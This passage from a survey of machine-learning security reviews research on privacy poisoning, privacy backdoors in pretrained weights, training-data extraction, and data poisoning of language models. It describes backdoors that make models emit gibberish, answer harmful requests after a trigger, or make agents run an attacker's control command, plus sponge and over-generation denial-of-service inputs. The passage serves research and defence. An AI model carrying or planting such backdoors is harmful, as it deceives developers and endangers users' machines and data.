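The eight copies made up about 0.03% of the training set. Poisoning helped the attacker most on images that had been hard to attack. For the 5% that were safest at first, four copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the most exposed 5% was already 73% and changed little. Membership inference is normally less of a threat to people whose records look ordinary, but this attack can make any record stand out.

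Before poisoning, the attack on gender did worse than a guess based on general statistics, so the clean model revealed almost nothing extra about the people in its training data. The six-digit numbers came from small versions of the language model GPT-2, and the attacker who needed only 230 guesses had also chosen the text just before the number. An attacker who could not choose that text gained less than half as much, measured in bits.

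The mislabelled copies lower the model's confidence in the target's true label, which may cause it to misclassify the target. The attacker uses that error only as a means of learning private information, so the attack belongs under privacy even though it works like an ordinary poisoning attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran 250 of these attacks at once, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.

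The attack in the third row of the table is indiscriminate. Two parties, such as two hospitals, train a model on their combined data, and one of them gives all its examples the same label. Cryptography can let the parties train the model without showing each other their data, but Huang and colleagues had already pointed out that it does not stop the resulting model from leaking information. Tramèr and colleagues add that a party can increase the leak just by choosing what data to contribute, while still following the protocol exactly.

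They expect training with differential privacy to prevent the targeted attack, but they tested a simpler defense that caps the penalty any one example can contribute during training. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of targeted poisoning but had no effect on the indiscriminate attack. A very strict cap brought ordinary membership inference close to chance, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

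### Traps in pretrained models

Many developers download a pretrained model and finetune it, which means training it further on their own data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that whoever supplies the model can plant a backdoor that stores some of the finetuning examples in the model's weights, unlike the usual kind of backdoor, which changes a model's output when a trigger appears.

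The trap is a single unit that computes $w \cdot x + b$ and passes the result on only if it is positive. The attacker sets $w$ and $b$ so that very few examples activate it. When an example $x$ does, training changes $w$ by some multiple of $x$ and $b$ by the same multiple of 1, so anyone who knows the original values can recover the example:

$$\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta b} = x$$

Later updates would normally overwrite this record, so Feng and Tramèr designed the trap so that the first update also switches the unit off for the rest of training. This works if the model misclassifies the captured example at that point, which happens about nine times in ten with ten classes. In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered CIFAR-10 images were indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered dozens of examples from larger image and text models.

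An attacker who could only query the finished model could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a given example had been in the finetuning data. For simple models, Feng and Tramèr also recovered whole finetuning examples using only queries, by adapting techniques for stealing models, known as model extraction.

They also tested the attack on models trained with a standard differentially private algorithm. The leakage stayed within the algorithm's guarantee but came close to the maximum allowed. Many developers had assumed that real attacks would fall far short of that maximum and had accepted values of $\varepsilon$ above 9. Under the 2011 definition, $\varepsilon = 9$ allows a response to be about 8,100 times as likely with one person's record as without it.

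A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes tampering that makes membership inference more accurate in image encoders and language models. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes computed from a model's files, so that users can detect an altered copy. Checksums don't help if the original supplier is the attacker.

These attacks fall between the two categories on the influence axis because the attacker affects training by tampering with the starting weights rather than the training data.

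### Extraction from language models

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text, so an attacker may be able to read the data directly from the output. The usual test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. In many studies the model always picks the most likely next token. In 2025 Hayes and others instead calculated the probability that a model would produce the passage when it picks tokens at random according to their likelihood. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the older test misses a lot of text that this method finds. It also cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

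A model may also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. To distinguish this from memorization, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. In each test, they gave the model 50 tokens and asked for the next 10 or 50.

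When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, compared with 1.84% of unseen passages. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data. Long matches are rarer than short ones but are much stronger evidence of extraction.

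Cooper and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. For each, they found a later book by the same author and removed any quotations from older works. They used the probability of the most probable 50-token passage left in the later book as the threshold for memorisation in the earlier one. The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and close to 0% of *Killer Instinct*.

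An attacker could not realistically extract most of that text. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. Cooper and colleagues therefore count text as extractable only if it is both memorised and obtainable within a realistic number of queries. With 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. An attacker who wants one particular passage would fail about seven times in eight, but one who will take any passage is almost sure to get one. The two attackers differ in specificity in the same way as a spammer with one advertisement and a spammer with many variants.

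But novels and Wikipedia entries aren't confidential, so these figures measure how much a model retains rather than how much privacy anyone has lost. For published books, the more obvious concern is copyright. The 2011 definition fits better when the training data come from a system's users. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies models that fill gaps anywhere in a text. Its tests on finetuned models include attempts to recover a user's private prompt from the model's known response.

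Exact matching can also miss a leak. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of models after their final stages of training. The study compared outputs with training data by meaning and found leakage that comparing the wording might miss. Exact wording matters less for a medical record than for a novel, because extracting an accurate paraphrase of the record is enough to breach privacy.

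## Backdoors and poisoned training data

Tramèr and colleagues caused mistakes to extract information, but in most research on poisoning the attacker's goal is the mistakes themselves. To plan them in a support vector machine or a neural network, the attacker has to predict how the whole model will turn out after training, and can't work one word at a time as with SpamBayes.

### One optimised example

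Biggio, Nelson and Laskov treated this prediction as an optimisation problem with two levels in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attacker adds a single example $x_c$, with a fixed label, to the training data of a classifier that separates two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is its answer. The attacker looks for

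$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)$$

Each $(x_k, y_k)$ is an example the attacker has set aside for testing, and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained on the original data plus $x_c$. The outer level is the search for the most damaging $x_c$, and the inner level is the training, which the attacker has to redo each time $x_c$ changes.

The quantity inside the sum is the hinge loss, the penalty that support vector machines use in training. An example of class $+1$ with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the sum even though the classifier got it right, and one with a score of $-0.5$ adds 1.5. The hinge loss changes gradually as $x_c$ moves, so the attacker can use it to work out which way to move $x_c$. A count of errors would rarely help with this, because it stays the same until a predicted label changes.

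The attacker copies a training example from one class and gives it the other class's label. After training the classifier, the attacker calculates which small change to the copy would raise the loss fastest, makes that change and retrains, repeating this until the gains become negligible. The calculation works because the boundary of a support vector machine depends on only some of the training examples and shifts smoothly as long as the same examples determine it, so each step has to be small.

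Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show in detail, adding one mislabelled digit gave an error rate of 2–5%, which rose to 15–20% after they optimised the image. When they optimised a 7 labelled as a 1, for example, its foot gradually straightened until the image looked more like a 1. The added image made up about 1% of the training data, roughly the same share that Nelson poisoned in his main experiments on SpamBayes.

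This attacker has advantages that a spammer lacks. The attacker knows all the training data, an assumption that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis. The attacker also sets the label of the poisoned example, whereas a spam filter's users label their own mail. As Biggio, Nelson and Laskov added more poisoned images, the error rate averaged over many runs grew steadily, but it varied a lot from run to run because the datasets were so small.

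The attack is indiscriminate because the sum covers all the test examples, and an error on any of them helps the attacker. In a spam filter, the label of the poisoned example would probably determine whether the attack harms availability or integrity. An example labelled spam would make the filter block legitimate mail, which harms availability, while one labelled legitimate would let spam through, which harms integrity.

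### Data that a network cannot learn from

The inner level is much harder to handle in a deep neural network than in a support vector machine. The attacker can compute a support vector machine's best solution exactly, but a network's final state depends on a long series of small updates. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a workaround that Muñoz-González and colleagues used in 2017. Their attacker runs only several steps of training, as a stand-in for the whole, and works out how the poisoned data affected those steps. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that poisoning of this kind lowered a deep network's accuracy only slightly.

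Huang, Ma and colleagues did far more damage by making the training data too easy. They wanted to help people who post photographs online and don't want companies to train models on them. The owner of an image adds noise too faint to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They choose the noise $\delta$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell\left(y, f_\theta(x + \delta)\right)\right]$$

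where $\theta$ stands for the weights of a practice network and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the noise. Both levels minimise the loss, whereas the attack on the support vector machine maximises one loss subject to the minimisation of another. The procedure alternates between training the practice network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further.

The more wrong a network is about an image, the more it learns from it. With this noise, the loss is close to zero almost from the start, so the image has little effect on the weights. If every image in a class carries the same noise, the network can also learn to recognise the noise and ignore the picture. Neither effect helps the network classify ordinary photographs, which don't have the noise.

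The table shows how well a standard network, ResNet-18, classified clean test images when every training image had its own noise.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Trained on clean images | Trained on images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10% | 96.0% | 8.2% |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| Small images (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| 100 classes from ImageNet | 1% | 60.4% | 12.2% |

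The noise was meant to reduce the network to random guessing, but did so only with the house numbers. It also worked on networks other than the one used to make it, cutting the accuracy of three others on CIFAR-10 to between 19% and 29%. Neither random noise that differed from image to image nor noise designed to increase the loss stopped the network from learning. A fixed random pattern for each class worked in the later stages of training, but a company could get around it by stopping training early.

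These figures come from an extreme case in which someone altered the entire training set. A person who posts 50 photographs controls a tiny part of what a company collects, and the company's model can still learn from everyone else's photographs. Adversarial training also defeats the protection, according to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022). In adversarial training, the learner keeps altering the images to make them harder to classify, which restores the loss that the noise had removed. The paper proposes a stronger noise to counter this.

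Judged by its effect, adding this noise is an indiscriminate training-time attack on availability, because it makes the finished model useless for its purpose. Huang, Ma and colleagues nevertheless call the person who adds the noise the "defender", and the noise is meant to protect personal data. The Berkeley researchers assumed that the learner's owner needed protection. Their scheme describes the damage here correctly, but under it the attacker may be the person with the better claim to the data.

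### How the damage grows with the amount of poison

Language models train on so much text that nobody could alter all of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much a language model's general quality suffers when someone corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its training text. They measured quality by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain, on average, as it is about the next token of a real text. They then compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

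$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained.

By a simple argument, $a$ should be 2. Training brings a model to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues proved this under general smoothness conditions, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

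Halder and colleagues' explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare, influential examples. Limiting their influence keeps out some poison but also loses some useful information, and the balance between the harm from poison and the lost information produces a fractional exponent. In a simplified model where $q$ describes how rare and influential these examples are, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the amount of data stays proportional to the number of parameters, and $2 - 2/q$ if data are plentiful. With $q = 3$, that gives 0.6 and about 1.33. They present the link from this model to real language models as a hypothesis.

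For any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls. Halder and colleagues also had to poison larger shares of the data than backdoor researchers do. An outsider who can add only a few hundred web pages to a training set of billions is unlikely to make a language model worse overall and would have a better chance with a narrower target.

### Changing the answer to one input

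The optimisation with two levels can serve a targeted attacker too, with a different outer level. Suppose the attacker wants a model to give the label $y_a$ to one input $x_t$, such as a particular photograph. If $f_{P}$ is the model that results from training on clean data plus a set $P$ of poisoned examples, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{P}\; \ell\left(y_a, f_{P}(x_t)\right)$$

This expression contains only one input, so the attacker gains nothing from errors on other inputs. The model's overall accuracy can therefore stay almost unchanged. For example, a poisoned spam filter might let through just one extra message.

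The poisoned examples don't have to include the target. Feature collision, an older technique, slightly alters a correctly labelled image so that the network represents it internally much like the target, which can make the network put the target in the wrong class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports that MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of training as the attacker optimises the data, worked considerably better. It can still be hard to make a network misclassify a particular input, as Jagielski and colleagues found when they tried the Witches' Brew attack on randomly chosen images.

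Many experiments labelled "targeted" target more than one input. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) used the same optimisation for two attacks on handwritten digits, one to lower accuracy in general and the other to make the classifier classify 8s as 3s. The second attack targets a class of inputs and is also error-specific, since the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

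With language models, the target can be a topic. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added text that favoured one of two entities, in the form of public online discussions, to models' training data. They measured how often each model preferred that entity. The table gives the results for a small model with 65 million parameters, averaged over three pairs of entities, before and after fine-tuning on examples of following instructions.

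| Poisoned share of training tokens | Preference before fine-tuning | Preference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

Cutting the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 0.001% reduced the effect before fine-tuning to about a sixth. About 40% of the effect remained after fine-tuning in models with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This attack needs no special wording in the user's question, so it affects anyone who asks about the topic. Ordinary training data may also discuss the topic and counteract the poison.

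### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor avoids that competition by tying the new behaviour to a trigger that ordinary data seldom or never contain. The attacker plants examples in which the trigger goes with the chosen behaviour, and the model learns the association along with everything else. Researchers use two main measures to judge the result. If $f_p$ is the poisoned model and $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added,

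$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_p(T(x)) \text{ shows the planted behaviour}]$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_p(x) \text{ is correct or normal}]$$

The attacker wants both a high success rate and high clean accuracy. Breaking the model completely would be an easy way to get a high success rate, and a model with no backdoor would also have high clean accuracy. A third measure, near-trigger accuracy, shows how precise the backdoor is by measuring how often the model answers normally when an input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger.

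A backdoor is hard to place on the specificity axis. To see why, take the filter function $F$ that Jagielski and colleagues used for attacks on subpopulations, and let $F(x) = 1$ if $x$ contains the trigger. In normal use, the group of inputs with the trigger may be empty, which makes the attack look as narrow as possible. But an attacker who can edit inputs can add the trigger to almost any of them, and the backdoor will then work. If the backdoor has a success rate of 95% and clean accuracy is unchanged, the model fails on nearly all possible inputs with the trigger but works as before on inputs without it.

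In the Berkeley game, a backdoor attacker usually needs both $A^{(train)}$, to plant the association, and $A^{(eval)}$, to put the trigger into later inputs. Nelson's pseudospam attack on SpamBayes already had this form, with a spammer's headers as the trigger. The narrow trigger didn't restrict what got through, because the spammer could put any advertisement under those headers.

### The gibberish backdoor

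In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports what they described as the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data up to then. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text mostly from the public web. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents.

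The two possibilities have different consequences as models grow. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and Souly and colleagues used the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They trained their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, on 12 billion tokens and their largest, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, attacking the largest model requires more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as attacking the smallest.

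The researchers trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

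To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish has high perplexity. They judged that an increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the backdoor created with 250 documents was weakest in the smallest model, where perplexity increased by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the others. The additional clean text therefore gave the larger models no visible protection.

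SpamBayes has a similar property, which suggests why the number of documents might matter more than the share. If a word appears in $n$ attack messages and in no other mail, its raw score is 1 and its smoothed score is

$$q = \frac{0.5 + n}{1 + n}$$

Ten attack messages bring an unseen word's score to about 0.95 whether the inbox holds a thousand messages or a million, because none of the other mail contains the word. If the word is common in legitimate mail, the same ten messages affect its score less as the inbox grows. A rare trigger is like the unseen word, and a topic that people often write about is like the common one. The comparison is loose, because a neural network's weights keep changing as it trains on other text, and clean training can gradually remove a backdoor.

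Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the model rarely switched languages when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the attack's success rate declined slowly, and the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't find a clear rule for which backdoors last longest.

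They also poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model would answer harmful requests followed by a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate.

The main experiment stopped after pretraining, so it couldn't show whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that attackers already found it harder to get any text into a developer's training data than to produce enough of it, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

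### Backdoors in agents

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour through all the later stages of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, to make the agents run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

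One kind of trigger tested was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was text that already occurs in ordinary requests at a chosen organisation, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the agent's inputs. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent, after all stages of training, ran the command at least once in 32 tries. The last two rows are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

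| Poisoned documents | Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0.0% |
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Ordinary text | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% |

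For this behaviour, 250 documents were not enough. This doesn't contradict the result from Souly and colleagues, because the experiments differed in almost every other way. The poisoned documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with an average of 1,680, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text. The two results for 50,000 documents fit no simple rule, and single runs may be too noisy to compare. Even with about 500,000 documents, the rare string's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three runs.

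Measuring success as "at least once in 32 tries" suits an attacker who needs only one error, like the spammer with many versions of an advertisement. For the largest model, the success rate per try was 50.9% with the ordinary text and 1.8% with the rare string. If every request had the same 1.8% chance, about 40% of requests would produce at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor therefore works fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest. The claim that a trigger works on any input holds only for strong backdoors.

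Later training did not remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate of the ordinary text rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of requests to agents. The rate was also higher in larger models, at 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from smallest to largest. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, however, larger models kept less of the planted preference. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning data contain nothing that would correct the response to a trigger, but this is a guess based on comparing two quite different experiments.

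A routine test would not have found the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On tasks without the trigger, the finished agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers check an agent's commands before the machine runs them, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

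An ordinary-text trigger also lets an attacker target an organisation chosen in advance. The attacker uses text that is common there, and staff set off the backdoor through their normal work. With a rare string, the attacker instead chooses which inputs fail, one at a time.

A trigger can be an event outside the input. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied models that an attacker has altered before release so that they behave safely until someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. After such fine-tuning, agents took harmful actions in up to 93.9% of cases, and a defense that uses the released model's safe behaviour as a reference reduced this to at most 14.2%. The specificity axis describes which inputs an attack affects, but here the attacker's choice determines which copies of a model misbehave, since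 copies that nobody fine-tunes stay safe whatever the input.

### One method, several goals

Backdoors can serve many different goals, because an attacker can plant almost any behaviour. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), earlier experiments used poisoned pretraining data to make models answer forbidden requests, reveal private text from a conversation and stop giving useful output. In NIST's terms, these are misuse, privacy and availability attacks, respectively. A backdoor that makes a spam filter pass an advertisement would be an integrity attack, and one that makes a chatbot refuse harmless questions would be an availability attack.

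Souly and colleagues call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack. Anthropic describes how an attacker could put the trigger on certain websites, so that a model that retrieves a page from one of them becomes unusable for that task. This harms people who want the model to read those pages, much as the attack on Autograph cut people off from a chosen resource. The attack fits the 2010 definition of availability as denial of service, but it involves no false positive because no filter has blocked anything.

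NIST classifies poisoning attacks on predictive systems by the range of inputs they affect. Under that criterion, the gibberish backdoor would be an integrity attack, because the model produces normal text without the trigger, although its effect is that of an availability attack.

The backdoors in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained are even harder to classify by goal. The planted command fetches its instructions from the attacker, who can change them at any time once the model is in use. The same backdoor could copy a user's files one week and delete them the next, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between attacking privacy and attacking availability when poisoning the data.

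## Sponge inputs and other attacks on computing time

An attacker with no access to a model's training can still make the model useless by slowing it down. This is a test-time availability attack, a class in which Barreno and colleagues found almost no examples in 2010.

Two of their own examples don't depend on any classification error. In the first, replies to forged spam flood an inbox. This takes a huge campaign, because some filters already blocked bounce messages by then. In the second, an innocent machine is blocked for intrusions it didn't send. The detector labels the intrusions correctly, and the mistake is about who sent them.

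The example closest to later work involves spam filters that analyse images for advertisements, which can take much longer than analysing text. An attacker could delay the victim's mail, or perhaps stop it altogether, by sending many emails with images. The attack depends only on how long the filter takes to analyse the images, not on how it labels them.

### How sponge inputs raise the cost

Ten years later, in *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues developed this idea into a general attack on neural networks. They believed it was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system. A sponge input has no more characters or pixels than an ordinary one but takes far more time or energy to process, so limits on the size or number of requests don't stop it.

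In language models, the extra cost comes from tokens. A model's vocabulary covers common words and word fragments, so unfamiliar text breaks into more pieces. In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, a rare 16-letter word takes 4 tokens, the same word with a typing error takes 7, and a string of 16 alternating letters and slashes takes 16. A translation model then writes its output one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and each step uses all the tokens so far. With the model's internal dimensions fixed, the work grows roughly as

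$$n_{in} \times n_{out}$$

where $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens. An attacker who gets four times as many tokens into the model and twenty times as many out of it makes it do about 80 times the work.

Many image networks replace every negative internal value with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications. A sponge image produces fewer zeros inside the network, so these chips have to do more multiplications.

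Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find sponge inputs. It starts with random inputs, measures the time or energy each one uses, keeps the tenth that use the most, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. An attacker only needs to be able to send inputs and time the replies, without access to the model's internals.

### From language models to a commercial translator

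The table compares sponge inputs with natural text of the same length. Shumailov and colleagues used knowledge of the models' internals for these results.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge input | Time, sponge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Resolving what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
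| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The attack did the most damage where a model could produce a long output or where odd text broke into many tokens. Random text already took a lot of computation on the pronoun task, so an attacker might not need to optimise the input. Sponge inputs were only partly effective against other models. Inputs made for one English-to-German model raised its energy use about 41-fold on a graphics processor (GPU), but raised the energy use of three other translation models only 1.8- to 2.8-fold.

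Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about how it worked. With inputs of 50 characters, they raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some replies ran to thousands of characters. This is an increase of up to 6,000-fold, but Gu, Gao and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that a very large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline rather than a large practical effect. To limit the harm, Shumailov and colleagues sent one request at a time and worked at night, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack slowed other users' translations.

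### The weaker effect on images

Sponge images raised energy use by only 1–3% over natural images. This figure comes from a simulated chip that skips zeros, because the differences were too small to observe reliably on real GPUs. The possible increase was also limited. On natural images, the simulated chip used 71–87% as much energy as one that skipped nothing, depending on the network, so an image that cancelled the whole saving would raise energy use by 15–41%.

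Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, re-created the attack on seven image models and got similar shares of non-zero values, within about 0.04 of the original figures on average. They did not measure energy, but they worked out why the attack reduces the number of zeros. The early layers of these networks look for patterns such as edges. A nearly blank image has none, so their outputs all lie close to zero. The network then rescales each output $x$ and keeps it only if the result is positive. When the scaling factor $\gamma$ is positive, this happens if

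$$x > \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance recorded in training, $\beta$ is a learned shift and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive, so a cluster of outputs near zero tends to pass as a whole. In one network, ResNet-18, 59% of values were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for optimised sponge images and 71% for almost uniform images that take no search to produce.

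An attacker who can influence training can do more. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered some of a model's training updates so that the finished model produced few zeros for any input, which almost eliminated the benefit of the specialised hardware. The attack suits someone the model's owner has paid to train it, or a participant in training shared among many devices.

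Most image models run on ordinary GPUs, which, as Gu and colleagues point out, generally don't skip zeros. The number of operations is therefore nearly the same for every image. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, instead attacked spiking neural networks, in which units exchange brief pulses and use almost no energy when silent. With full knowledge of a network, they multiplied operations by 1.5 to 2.6 while keeping the predicted class the same for at least 98% of inputs. That attack needs a separate calculation for each input. A single fixed disturbance, which an attacker could build into a sensor's software, multiplied operations by only 1.09 to 1.24. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy from a chip's published figures rather than measuring it.

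Raptis and Stratigopoulos also describe how researchers failed to apply the original method to YOLO, a program that finds objects in images. Those researchers then targeted a later step, in which the program compares overlapping candidate boxes and discards duplicates. The work in this step can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an altered image that produces thousands of phantom candidates slows it down.

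Gu and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, Groundswell, that increased the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector still found only 18% of the original objects. Under a weaker version, it found 64% of them, but processing took 24.0 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond limit that the attack's designers assumed for a self-driving car. An independent evaluation of four similar attacks found that they didn't transfer between versions of YOLO, and that each of three defenses removed their effect on the number of detections.

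### Outputs that don't stop

A chatbot, like a translation model, keeps writing until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, looked for short prompts that delay the end marker, using only the text that the model returned and knowledge of how it splits text into tokens. One of their methods evolves prompts of three to seven English-like tokens. It gives each prompt the score

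$$L - 2\ell - 5(B - i)$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\ell$ the length of the prompt, $B$ the output limit and $i$ the position of the end marker. The last term disappears if the model never stops by itself. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a five-token prompt scores 9,990 if the output runs to the limit but about −44,000 if it ends after 1,000 tokens. The search therefore strongly favours prompts that keep the model from stopping at all.

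Manu and colleagues measured output length in multiples of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Prompts from the evolutionary search made Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, write 1.39 windows of text on average. A second attacker, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, reached 2.70, and 46% of its attempts hit the output limit. The test conditions favored the attackers, because the model continued raw text and the limit was far above what most uses need. A service with a low limit would cut these outputs short.

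Reasoning models are harder to protect with a low limit because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a difficult question can legitimately need thousands of tokens. Gu and colleagues cite a report that one innocuous-looking prompt can trigger tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In another attack, OverThink, the attacker puts text that prolongs the reasoning in a document that the model retrieves, so the person asking the question may have done nothing unusual. The final answer can still be right, so a defender who checks only answers can miss the attack.

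### One long request in a shared queue

A long output takes a lot of computing time, but whether it delays other users depends on how the server shares its time and memory. Suppose ten ordinary requests, each needing 2 seconds, arrive just after a request that needs 60 seconds. If the server handles one request at a time, the ordinary requests wait an average of 69 seconds to start, compared with 9 seconds without the long one.

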